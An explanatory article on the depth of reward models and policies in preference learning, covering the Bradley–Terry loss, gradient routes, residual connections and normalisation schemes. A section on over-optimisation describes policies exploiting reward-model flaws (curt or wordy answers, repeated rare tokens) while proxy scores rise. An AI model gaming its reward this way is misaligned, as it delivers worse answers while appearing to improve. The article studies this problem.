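# Training Very Deep Reward Models and Policies for Preference Learning

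## What does depth mean in preference learning?

Preference learning trains machine-learning models from comparisons. A person or another AI system marks the better of two outputs, and a model learns from many such judgments what to produce. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Robotics researchers use the same idea to teach simulated bodies to walk or open doors, tasks for which a good scoring formula is hard to write by hand. Both usually involve two neural networks. A *reward model* scores outputs, and a *policy* produces the outputs and learns to obtain high scores.

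A neural network's depth is its number of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. Training uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the error. An algorithm computes the gradient backwards from the last layer, multiplying at each layer by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of that layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. The classic difficulty with very deep networks is that the product of so many matrices can shrink to almost zero or grow extremely large.

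In preference learning, "depth" can mean the number of layers in the reward model, the number of layers in the policy, or the length of the path a gradient travels back through the many differentiable steps that produce an output. Which of these affects the policy's gradient depends on how the reward reaches the policy.

### From one comparison to a trained policy

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang et al., 2025) illustrates the process with the prompt "What is the function of mitochondria in a cell?" Response A is one sentence that calls mitochondria the powerhouses of the cell. Response B is longer and sounds more technical, but it describes mitochondria as building the cell's proteins, which is mostly the work of ribosomes. The human preference is for A, and that label is the only training signal, with no score or explanation.

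The reward model has to turn many labels of this kind into a score for any response. For text, developers usually start from a pretrained language model. They remove the part that predicts the next word and keep the stack of layers, the *backbone*, which reads the prompt and the response together. On top they put a *scalar head*, a single linear map that turns the backbone's output at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) into one number:

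$$r_\phi(x,y) = w^\top h_{\text{last}} + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\phi$ is all the weights in the reward model, $h_{\text{last}}$ is the vector the top layer produces at the last token, and $w$ and $b$ are the head's weights. The last token is the natural place to read the score because these models process text from left to right, so only the vector at that position depends on the whole response. In an example from Huo and colleagues, the reward model RM-Mistral-7B gives response A a score of 1.23 and response B a score of −0.92.

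To connect scores with labels, the standard recipe borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It takes the probability that a judge prefers A to B to be $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between the two mitochondria scores is 2.15, which gives a probability of about 0.90. The *Bradley–Terry loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label the annotator actually chose:

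$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. For this pair the loss is about 0.11. Had the annotator preferred B, it would have been about 2.26. Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset, which drives the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart, with the strongest push on pairs that the model orders wrongly.

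The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither, so a score of 1.23 has no meaning by itself.

The policy is trained next. It starts as a language model that can already follow instructions, and it generates responses to a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely and those of low-scoring responses less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces this procedure to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI system trained with about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

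Left to itself this procedure would chase the score wherever it led, so the usual objective includes a charge for moving away from a *reference policy*, typically a frozen copy of the policy as it was before this stage:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses that the policy itself generates. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty, which is small for slight shifts from the reference and large for text that the reference would almost never have written.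 If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become twice as likely as the reference to give response A, the penalty on that response is $0.1 \times \log 2$, or 0.07, and its net reward falls from 1.23 to 1.16. For a response that has become a million times likelier, the penalty is 1.38, which is more than A's entire score.

### The score and the thing it stands for

The penalty exists because the reward model is an approximation. Its output is the *proxy reward*, the learned score that training optimises. The *true reward* is the quality that score is meant to measure, such as how useful people find the answer. *Over-optimisation* is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but the true reward falls.

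The mitochondria pair shows how the two can differ. Response A is both more accurate and shorter than B. A reward model that had learned only "shorter is better" would order this pair correctly and get a low loss on it. Huo and colleagues make the same point about their example, where the scores do not show whether correctness, brevity or both produced them. A policy trained against a reward model that prefers brevity would learn to give curt answers, and its scores would keep rising.

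Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy improves at the task it was set, even on new prompts, but that task was slightly wrong. Typical results are unhelpful answers that are wordy and sound confident, or rare tokens repeated because a quirk of the reward model favours them. In one case that Lambert reproduces, gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to a held-out reward model after about 150,000 training samples.

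Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF. Some gap between proxy and true reward does seem unavoidable, but "unavoidable" seems a little strong for the damage, since developers can raise the KL coefficient $\beta$ or stop training early. A higher proxy reward is therefore not enough to show that a deeper policy is better, because the policy may only have become better at finding the reward model's mistakes.

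### How deep the networks are

The two settings in which people study preference learning use very different networks. In simulated control, the reward model is small and starts from random weights. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, train simulated walkers and runners with a reward model of three hidden layers, 256 units each, and a policy of two hidden layers, 1,024 units each. The reward model takes the body's current state and action and produces a reward for that single time step, which a final tanh function keeps between −1 and 1. A comparison covers two segments of behaviour, typically 50 steps long, and the Bradley–Terry formula applies to the (discounted) sums of the step rewards. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, use almost the same thing for robot arms: three networks side by side, each with three layers of 256 units, a design they take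 from an earlier algorithm called PEBBLE. (The "residual" in their title refers to a learned correction added to a hand-made or pre-existing reward. They took the idea from networks with residual connections, the paths that let signals bypass a block of layers, but what they add together is two rewards, not the input and output of a block.)

Both groups generate their labels from a scripted teacher that has access to a hidden reward function. They can therefore check the final policy against the true reward, which language researchers can rarely do.

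Language reward models inherit their depth from the pretrained model they are built on, and nobody chooses the number of layers with preferences in mind. Skywork, an AI developer, built one widely available reward model on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and passes a vector of 4,096 numbers from each to the next. Qwen's *WorldPM 72B* has the 80 layers of the Qwen2.5 model of that size. *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural norms, puts new scalar heads on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, which have 28 and 36 layers. In each case the head adds one linear map with a few thousand weights, so practically all the depth is in layers that were pretrained before any training on preferences.

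A control reward model like the ones Driss and colleagues use has roughly 150,000 weights. An 8-billion-parameter language model has about 50,000 times as many weights, but only about ten times as many layers. The layer counts are only roughly comparable, because a layer in a control network is one matrix followed by a simple nonlinear function, while a layer in a Transformer (the design behind current language models) contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block with several matrices.

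Parameter count is a poor guide to depth. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers, while the wider 7-billion-parameter model has 28. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters and that larger ones usually generalize better to new data. This evidence comes from preference training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because depth, width and pretraining all change together. Comparing the two models in *CRISP* raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because they differ in both depth and width, and the larger one was trained with half the learning rate of the smaller.

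### Two routes from reward to policy

After the reward model scores a response, there are two ways to compute the update to the policy's weights, and they treat the reward model's layers quite differently.

The first is the *score-function gradient*, which standard RLHF algorithms for language models use. (The "score" in the name is a term from statistics for the derivative of a log-probability; it isn't the reward model's output.) Leave the KL penalty aside and write the expected reward for one prompt as a sum over all possible responses, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r_\phi(x,y)$. The policy's weights $\theta$ appear only in the probabilities. Differentiating, and using the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, gives

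$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses that the policy generates, so an algorithm can estimate it from a few samples. Implementations also subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward in the batch, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. If the policy had produced the two mitochondria answers, their average reward would be 0.155. The update would then raise the log-probability of A and lower that of B, each with weight 1.075.

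The reward model enters this formula as a number, and its Jacobian does not appear. If a person typed in the same two scores that an 80-layer reward model produced, the policy's update would be identical. The reward model's depth can affect the policy only through whether its scores rank good responses above bad ones and how far apart those scores are. A vanishing gradient inside the reward model is a problem for training that model, but it cannot propagate into the policy.

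The second route is the *pathwise gradient*. It requires the output to be a smooth function of the policy's weights and some random noise, $y = g_\theta(x,\varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a fixed distribution. Then the chain rule runs straight through the sample:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\left(\frac{\partial g_\theta(x,\varepsilon)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_y\, r_\phi(x,y)\right]$$

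The factor $\nabla_y r_\phi$ is the transpose of the reward model's Jacobian, which has a single row because the reward is a single number. That Jacobian is the product of the Jacobians of all the reward model's layers. The pathwise gradient therefore provides much more information per sample than the score-function gradient. For an image that scored 1.23, the score-function gradient uses only that score, while the pathwise gradient uses the direction in which to change each pixel to raise it. However, the policy now depends on the reward model's slopes as well as its values, and the Bradley–Terry loss compares only values.

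The second route doesn't work for ordinary text generation because tokens are discrete. A tiny change in the policy's weights either leaves the sampled token unchanged or swaps it for another, so there is no useful derivative to pass back. Robot actions are continuous, so a derivative can pass through them. Driss and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both train their policies with soft actor-critic, which adds a network, the critic, to estimate an action's total future reward. The policy's gradient runs through the critic by the pathwise route. But the critic learns from rewards that the reward model has already computed and stored as plain numbers, so the reward model's Jacobian does not enter the policy update here either.

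The third meaning of depth is the number of layers a gradient crosses on the pathwise route. A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and cleans it up over many steps, each a full pass through the same network. With 50 steps, 30 layers per pass and a 30-layer reward model, a gradient from the score back to the first step crosses 1,530 layers, though neither network has more than 30. A language model also needs hundreds of sequential passes to write a 500-token answer. Under the score-function gradient, however, the algorithm takes the finished text as given and computes the log-probabilities of all 500 tokens in one parallel pass, so the gradient crosses the policy's layers only once, however long the answer is.

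## What do residual connections and normalisation change in a deep network?

The reward model and the policy both learn by backpropagation, which carries the gradient from the last layer back to the first. The reward model is trained on the Bradley–Terry loss and the policy on reward-weighted log-probabilities, but below the top layer the calculation is the same. How well backpropagation works in a deep network depends heavily on whether the network has residual connections and where it applies normalisation, which rescales the numbers passed between layers. Almost all the evidence on both comes from language-model pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token of ordinary text without preference labels.

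### A product of Jacobians

Write $h_0$ for the network's input and $h_\ell = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ for the output of layer $\ell$. Nudge $h_{\ell-1}$ by a small vector $\delta$, and $h_\ell$ moves by about $J_\ell\,\delta$, where $J_\ell = \partial h_\ell/\partial h_{\ell-1}$ is the layer's Jacobian. The next layer multiplies that movement by $J_{\ell+1}$, and so on to the top. The gradient of the loss passes through the same matrices in the opposite direction, so in a network of $L$ layers

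$$\nabla_{h_\ell}\mathcal{L} = J_{\ell+1}^\top\, J_{\ell+2}^\top \cdots J_L^\top\; \nabla_{h_L}\mathcal{L}$$

Multiplying the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_\ell$ by the derivative of $h_\ell$ with respect to the layer's weights gives the gradient for those weights. The update to the bottom layer therefore depends on the Jacobian of every layer above it.

Suppose that every Jacobian multiplies the gradient's length by the same factor, its gain. The gains compound like interest:

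| Layers crossed | Gain of 0.9 per layer | Gain of 1.1 per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| 32 | 0.034 | 21 |
| 80 | 0.0002 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 14,000 |

The reward models in simulated control have three layers. The Llama backbone under Skywork's reward model has 32, and WorldPM 72B has 80. A gain of 0.9 per layer is harmless over three layers but ruinous over 32 or 80. Real Jacobians stretch some directions and shrink others, so no layer has a single gain, but the arithmetic still shows why a plain stack of 100 layers is so hard to train. The gain at every layer would have to stay within about 1% of 1 throughout training.

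### What a bypass does to the product

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$, so the block only has to compute a correction. Its Jacobian is $I + A_\ell$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A_\ell$ is the Jacobian of $F_\ell$. For two blocks in a row the product is

$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1$$

Each term is a route for the gradient. $A_2A_1$ goes through both blocks, $A_1$ and $A_2$ go through one each, and $I$ bypasses both. A hundred residual blocks give $2^{100}$ routes, including one that carries the gradient from top to bottom unchanged, while a plain stack has only the route through every layer.

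The size of the whole product depends on the corrections $A_\ell$ as well as the identity term. If each correction changes a vector by a tenth of its length in a random direction, the change is nearly at right angles to the vector in high dimensions and adds about 1% to its squared length. Over 100 blocks, this multiplies the squared length by about 2.7 and the length by about 1.6. If every correction instead pointed along the vector it acted on, each block would multiply the length by 1.1, and the total would be 14,000 again. Residual connections keep the product near one as long as the corrections are small and don't line up.

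### Where the normalisation goes

Layer normalisation takes the $d$ numbers in a vector $x$, subtracts their mean $\mu$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and multiplies each by a learned gain:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A Transformer layer contains two blocks, attention and feed-forward, each with its own residual connection and normalisation. The original Transformer of 2017 used Post-LN, which normalises the sum after each residual addition. Most current language models, including the GPT, Llama and Mistral families, use Pre-LN, which normalises the input of each block and leaves the sum unnormalised. Many current models also use RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalisation that skips subtracting the mean, but the difference doesn't matter here.

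Doubling $x$ leaves $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ unchanged, so the larger a vector already is, the less a given nudge to it matters. Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, work out that for a wide layer the Jacobian of normalisation is close to $I/\sigma$. (This takes the learned gains to be one.) The two arrangements then have these Jacobians:

$$\text{Post-LN:}\quad y = \mathrm{LN}\big(x + F(x)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I + \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right)$$

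$$\text{Pre-LN:}\quad y = x + F\big(\mathrm{LN}(x)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} \approx I + \frac{1}{\sigma}\,F'\big(\mathrm{LN}(x)\big)$$

In Post-LN, the factor $1/\sigma$ multiplies both the correction and the identity term. A 24-layer Transformer has 48 blocks, and if $\sigma$ is 1.1 at each of them, only about 1% of the gradient reaches the bottom through the identity term. Li and colleagues observe that $\sigma$ grows above one during training. In Pre-LN, the factor multiplies only the correction, so the identity term stays intact at any depth.

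To check this, Li and colleagues trained two 12-layer language models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalised. At the start of training, the Post-LN model had large gradients in its late layers and vanishing gradients in its early layers, while the Pre-LN model had healthy gradients in its early layers and weaker ones in its late layers. Both runs used Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. A small gradient therefore doesn't necessarily produce a small update, which makes the gradient norms weaker evidence than they seem.

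In the same paper, Post-LN came close to Pre-LN at 71 and 130 million parameters, with a perplexity of 26.95 against 26.78 at 130 million. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.) At 250 million and 1 billion parameters, Post-LN failed to train, with a perplexity of about 1,400 against around 20 for Pre-LN. The failed models had 24 layers rather than 12, which fits the argument about compounding, though they were also wider. A badly chosen learning rate could be part of the cause, but Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, tuned the rate separately for each method and still could not get Post-LN to converge well at 1.3 billion parameters.

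### Why late blocks change little under Pre-LN

Pre-LN has its own drawback. Nothing rescales the running sum, called the *residual stream*, so this vector keeps getting longer as each block adds to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument for this growth. If each block adds an independent random vector of length one, the cross terms average to zero and the expected squared length after $L$ blocks is $L$. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives the same linear growth in variance for a full Transformer with attention and feed-forward blocks.

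Each block receives a normalised input, so its output stays about the same size while the stream grows. If each update has length one and is at right angles to the stream, the second update turns the stream by 45 degrees, while the 101st is added to a stream of length ten and turns it by less than six degrees. Since $\sigma$ grows like $\sqrt{\ell}$, the correction in the Pre-LN formula shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, and the Jacobian of a late block approaches the identity. Gradients therefore pass through a late block easily, because the block changes the stream very little.

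Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA-2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining, and tested the remaining network on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Removing a layer after about the eighteenth usually lowered the score only slightly. They also measured the angular distance between the vectors entering successive layers, where 1 means opposite directions. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half the layers were within 0.2 of the one before, and in LLaMA-2-13B the distance was close to zero over the final third of the network. In BERT-Large, an older Post-LN model, early layers instead mattered less than late ones. BERT differs from the other models in many ways besides normalisation, so a matched pair of 130-million-parameter models is again the better comparison. In that pair, too, the late layers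 mattered most under Post-LN and the early ones under Pre-LN.

Llama and Qwen models also supply the backbones of many reward models, which therefore start out with late layers that barely alter the stream.

In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Pre-LN models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers at the same width, using the best learning rate for each. They counted a layer as useful if replacing it with the best-fitting linear map raised the loss by more than 10%. The share of useful layers fell from 0.75 at 12 layers to 0.53 at 32. A table in the same paper instead counts 12 of 12 and 18 of 32 layers as useful, so the drop is clear but its size is uncertain. The deepest model still performed best, with a perplexity of 13.47 against 13.72, but it had 2.3 billion parameters against 900 million, so the improvement may not come from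 depth.

### How fast the variance really grows

The abstract of Sun and colleagues' paper says that the variance under Pre-LN "exponentially grows with the model depth". Their lemma says something weaker. It puts the variance after $L$ layers between a linear and an exponential function of $L$:

$$\Theta(L) \;\le\; \sigma^2_{x_L} \;\le\; \Theta\big(\exp(L)\big)$$

Here $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The exponential is an upper bound, and the lemma describes the growth as sub-exponential. In the underlying formula, each layer multiplies the variance $\sigma^2$ by about $1 + 1/\sigma$, which is the same as adding $\sigma$ to it. With all constants set to one and a starting variance of one, the variance at layer 32 is about 250, close to $L^2/4$. If the variance doubled every other layer, it would be about 46,000 by then.

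Normalisation makes exponential growth difficult. If a block's input has a fixed length and its weights are no larger than those of the other blocks, it can add at most some fixed length $c$ to the stream. After $L$ blocks the stream has grown by at most $Lc$, so its variance grows at most quadratically with depth. Exponential growth would require weights or learned gains $\gamma$ that grow exponentially with depth. In a 24-layer Pre-LN model that Srivastava and Kanan trained, the input gains roughly doubled from the first layer to the last, which can speed up the growth but is far from exponential.

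Measurements show that variance grows substantially with depth. Sun and colleagues plot rising variance across the layers of a 130-million-parameter model after 10,000 training steps, and Muhtar and colleagues find that the last layer's variance increases as they add layers. But the models have at most 32 layers, so it is hard to tell whether the growth is quadratic or slowly exponential.

If $\sigma$ grew exponentially with depth, the corrections $1/\sigma$ would shrink so fast that their sum would stay below a fixed limit, and in a very deep network all the layers beyond some depth would together contribute almost nothing. With linear growth in variance, the corrections shrink like $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ and their sum keeps growing, like $2\sqrt{L}$. Quadrupling the depth then roughly doubles the total correction, which is a small gain for the extra computation, but the added layers still contribute.

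### Four remedies

Researchers have proposed many changes to the block. Four of them recur in this literature:

| Method | Update |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm Scaling (LNS) | $y = x + F\big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}\,\mathrm{LN}(x)\big)$ in layer $\ell$ |
| Mix-LN | Post-LN in the first $\lfloor aL \rfloor$ layers, Pre-LN in the rest |
| Peri-LN (also called Sandwich-LN) | $y = x + \mathrm{LN}_{\text{out}}\big(F(\mathrm{LN}_{\text{in}}(x))\big)$ |
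| DeepNet | $y = \mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha x + F(x)\big)$, with $\alpha = (2L)^{1/4}$ and smaller initial weights |

LNS, proposed by Sun and colleagues, divides the input to each block by the square root of the layer's number $\ell$, so layer 16 receives a quarter of the usual signal. In their formula, the variance then grows by a factor of $1 + 1/(\sqrt{\ell}\,\sigma)$ per layer. With the constants again set to one, the variance is 32 at layer 32, compared with 250 for plain Pre-LN. Sun and colleagues report better pretraining results than Pre-LN at sizes from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. They advise against combining LNS with scaled initialisation, a common practice of starting some weights smaller in deeper models, because doing so weakens the benefit.

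Tests by other groups cast doubt on the explanation. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) finds no benefit from LNS on any of three measures of how much a network uses its later layers. If anything, LNS concentrated the computation in earlier layers. Srivastava and Kanan found that the learned gains in a 24-layer LNS model had largely undone the scaling. The fixed factor alone would fall to 0.20 by the last layer, but the combined gain at the attention input never fell below about 0.75 of its value in the first layer. LNS may well lower the loss for some reason other than the proposed one.

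Mix-LN combines Post-LN and Pre-LN because they have opposite weaknesses. With $a = 0.25$, a 24-layer model has six Post-LN layers at the bottom, few enough to limit the compounding of $1/\sigma$, and 18 Pre-LN layers above them. In the paper's 1-billion-parameter runs, this lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 18.18. However, $a = 0.5$ gave a slightly worse result than plain Pre-LN, and at 7 billion parameters, keeping training stable required cutting $a$ to 6.25%, or two of 32 layers.

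Peri-LN normalises each block's output as well as its input, which fixes the size of what the block adds to the residual stream. Very large weights therefore can't make a block dominate the stream unless its learned output gain also grows. The stream still grows in norm with each addition, so late blocks tend to change it less than early ones.

DeepNet returns to Post-LN but strengthens the direct route around each block. It multiplies the block's input by $\alpha$, which is 3.8 for 100 layers, so the input outweighs the block's output in the sum before normalisation. At initialisation, it also multiplies the feed-forward weights and two of the attention matrices by $(8L)^{-1/4}$, which is 0.19 for 100 layers. The two attention matrices act one after the other, so attention outputs shrink to about 0.035 of their usual size. If the usual size is one, the direct route keeps about 99% of the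 gradient over all 200 blocks at initialisation. In plain Post-LN with outputs of size one, each block would cut the gradient on the direct route to 71%, and hardly any would remain after 200 blocks. DeepNet's update rule still diverged in Li and colleagues' 24-layer runs at 1 billion parameters, at a learning rate they used for every method.

### Adding layers, and trading width for them

Most of these comparisons stop at 32 layers. Srivastava and Kanan went to 512. They fixed the width at 128 and trained language models with 48, 96, 192, 256, 384 and 512 layers, which took the parameter count from 18 million to 111 million. Their own method, LayerRoPE, also scales blocks by depth, but it learns how much and does so on both sides of the block:

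$$y = x + g^{\text{out}}_\ell \odot F\big(g^{\text{in}}_\ell \odot \hat{x}\big), \qquad g_\ell = e^{a}(\ell+1)^{b}\,R_\ell\,\gamma$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the normalised input, $\ell$ is the depth index, starting from zero, $\gamma$ is a vector of gains shared by all layers, $a$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $R_\ell$ rotates pairs of entries by an angle that depends on depth. Inputs and outputs have their own values of each. In the language-model runs, every $b$ starts at $-0.5$, which gives the input the same square-root scaling as LNS.

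With one learning rate for all methods, Post-LN diverged from 192 layers on. Peri-LN and LNS got worse beyond 96, and Pre-LN stopped improving after 256 and was worse at 512. DeepNet improved at every depth, but its loss stayed well above LayerRoPE's. Srivastava and Kanan repeated the comparison with the best learning rate for each method at each depth. Post-LN now trained up to 256 layers, but it degraded sharply at 384 and diverged at every rate at 512. Peri-LN and LNS still degraded beyond 96 layers, although both had beaten Pre-LN in the pair's 24-layer models of 1.3 billion parameters, with average accuracies of 51.6% and 50.9% on seven tasks against 48.0%.

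LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every depth, and its learned settings are evidence against the idea that variance growth is itself the problem. The output exponents turned positive during training. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the multiplier on what a block adds to the stream grew 6- to 25-fold from the first layer to the last, while the inputs stayed damped. The stream ended with four times the variance of plain Pre-LN and 14 times that of LNS. (These ratios imply that Pre-LN's variance was only about 3.5 times that of LNS, whereas the formulas above would give about six at 24 layers.) The size of a block's contribution relative to the stream seems to be what matters, and either shrinking the stream or letting late blocks add more can protect it.

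These results come from a preprint by the method's own developers, with at most two random seeds per depth. The networks were also very narrow, with a width of 128, which is 32 times narrower than Llama-3.1-8B. The experiments left out weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and gradient clipping for the sake of a fair comparison. Both are standard in large-scale training, and Muhtar and colleagues found that weight decay is associated with lower variance and better use of layers. The older methods could well fail at different depths under a normal training recipe.

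Adding layers at a fixed width also adds parameters, so *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made deeper models narrower to keep the total at about 400 million. The models ranged from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 70 layers of width 640, and the learning rate was tuned for each architecture. Pre-LN got worse with depth, with a loss of 2.759 at 16 layers and 2.782 at 32. Peri-LN, LNS and DeepNet's rule showed weak or uneven trends and did best at shallow or intermediate depths.

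Two designs that change the residual pathway did improve with depth. Hyper-connections keep four parallel streams and learn how to mix them, and their loss fell from 2.729 at 16 layers to 2.699 at 32. Attention residuals give each block a learned weighted average of all earlier blocks' outputs, and their loss fell from 2.751 to 2.718 over the same range. Both kept improving up to 70 layers. Wang and colleagues also swapped pairs of layers in the last three quarters of the 32-layer models. About 8% of swaps changed the loss by more than 15% under Pre-LN, compared with 35% with hyper-connections and 46% with attention residuals. The late layers in the newer designs were therefore much less interchangeable.

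Versions of the two designs that used fewer resources or were more stable lost much of this advantage. One of them, a constrained form of hyper-connections, forces each mixing matrix to be close to a weighted average, which keeps signals from exploding. But multiplying these matrices over many layers averages the streams repeatedly, and the four streams ended up carrying nearly the same information.

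Narrow models use fewer parameters for their vocabulary tables, which leaves more for the layers and could confound the comparison. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the layers' own parameters fixed at about 300 million, and the trends held. At 1.6 billion parameters, attention residuals still gained from depth, but hyper-connections no longer clearly did. The extra layers also increased the computation needed to process a 4,096-token text, by nearly half from the shallowest shape to the deepest. The researchers did not create any of the designs that did well. The unfavourable result for LNS does not come from a rival group either, since one of the researchers, Shiwei Liu, co-wrote the papers on LNS and Mix-LN.

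Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256 layers in Srivastava and Kanan's runs, but got worse between 16 and 32 layers in Wang and colleagues' runs. These findings are compatible because Srivastava and Kanan added parameters with each new layer, while Wang and colleagues took them from elsewhere in the model. The second experiment is the relevant one for a developer choosing between backbones of equal size, and it gives no reason to prefer the deeper Pre-LN model.

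### Fine-tuning and preference training

None of the depth comparisons includes a reward model or a policy trained against one. A developer who adds a scalar head to a pretrained model also keeps its normalisation, because the weights have adapted to it. The practical question is therefore whether a model pretrained with a different block design learns better during preference training.

Sun and colleagues, who developed LNS, report that its gains carry over to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Li and colleagues report the same for their method, Mix-LN. They fine-tuned their pretrained models on common-sense questions and tested them on seven benchmarks. Compared with Pre-LN, Mix-LN raised the average score from 36.9% to 41.3% at 250 million parameters and from 43.0% to 44.7% at 1 billion. More than half of the gain at 250 million comes from BoolQ, a benchmark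 of yes-or-no questions on which the Pre-LN model scored 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. At 1 billion parameters, the two models scored about the same on BoolQ. The remaining improvement is modest, as one would expect from a slightly better pretrained model.

Li and colleagues also trained their two 1-billion-parameter models on preferences, using the InstructGPT procedure and UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-labelled comparisons. The Mix-LN model finished with a reward of 1.32, against 0.75 for Pre-LN. If the same reward model scored both, that gap implies a 64% chance under the Bradley–Terry formula that a judge would prefer the Mix-LN model's answer. But this is the proxy reward that training optimised, and they report only one final figure for each model, without repeated runs or a separate measure of quality. Both models have 24 layers, so the test compares normalisation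 at only one depth. Mix-LN also started from a better pretrained model, so the test can't show how much of its higher reward came from that and how much from better gradients during preference training.

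## How does a preference label become a gradient?

Residual connections and normalisation determine how well a gradient travels down through a backbone. The gradient starts at the top, with one label on one pair of responses. Its size there depends on how badly the reward model scores the pair and how differently the backbone represents the two responses. The experiments on this point come from preference training, but none of them varies depth while holding width and pretraining fixed.

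### The error factor

Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the scores of the preferred and the rejected response (the subscripts stand for winner and loser), and let $d = r_w - r_l$. The Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, and its derivative with respect to $d$ is $-\sigma(-d)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = -\,\sigma(-d)\,\big(\nabla_\phi r_w - \nabla_\phi r_l\big)$$

The number $\sigma(-d)$ is the error factor. It equals the probability that the model gives to the label the annotator did not choose.

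| Score difference $d$ | Error factor $\sigma(-d)$ |
|---|---|
| −5 (ranked wrongly) | 0.993 |
| 0 (tied) | 0.5 |
| 2.15 (the mitochondria pair) | 0.104 |
| 5 (ranked correctly) | 0.007 |

The factor saturates at both ends. A pair ranked wrongly by 50 contributes barely more to the gradient than one ranked wrongly by 5, which limits the damage a single bad label can do. But a pair ranked wrongly by 5 contributes as much as about 148 pairs ranked correctly by 5, if their score gradients are the same size. Late in training, most of the gradient therefore comes from pairs that are hard or mislabelled.

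The factor never reaches zero, so the loss keeps pushing correctly ranked scores apart, but more and more slowly. If the score gradients stay the same, widening the gap from 0 to 10 takes about 145 times as long as widening it from 0 to 5.

Saturation is easy to confuse with the vanishing gradients of a badly built deep network. A reward model that ranks its training pairs correctly by wide margins has tiny gradients in every layer, even if its Jacobians don't shrink gradients during backpropagation. A developer who sees gradient norms collapse should check the score differences before concluding that depth is the cause.

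### Pairs that look alike

The other factor, the difference between the two score gradients, splits into a part for the scalar head and a part for the backbone. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the backbone's final vectors for the two responses, $w$ the head's weights as before, and $\psi$ the weights of the backbone. Then

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = -\sigma(-d)\,(h_w - h_l), \qquad \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L} = -\sigma(-d)\,(G_w - G_l)^\top w$$

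where $G_w$ and $G_l$ are the derivatives of the two final vectors with respect to the backbone's weights. The head's bias $b$ gets no gradient at all, because it cancels in the difference.

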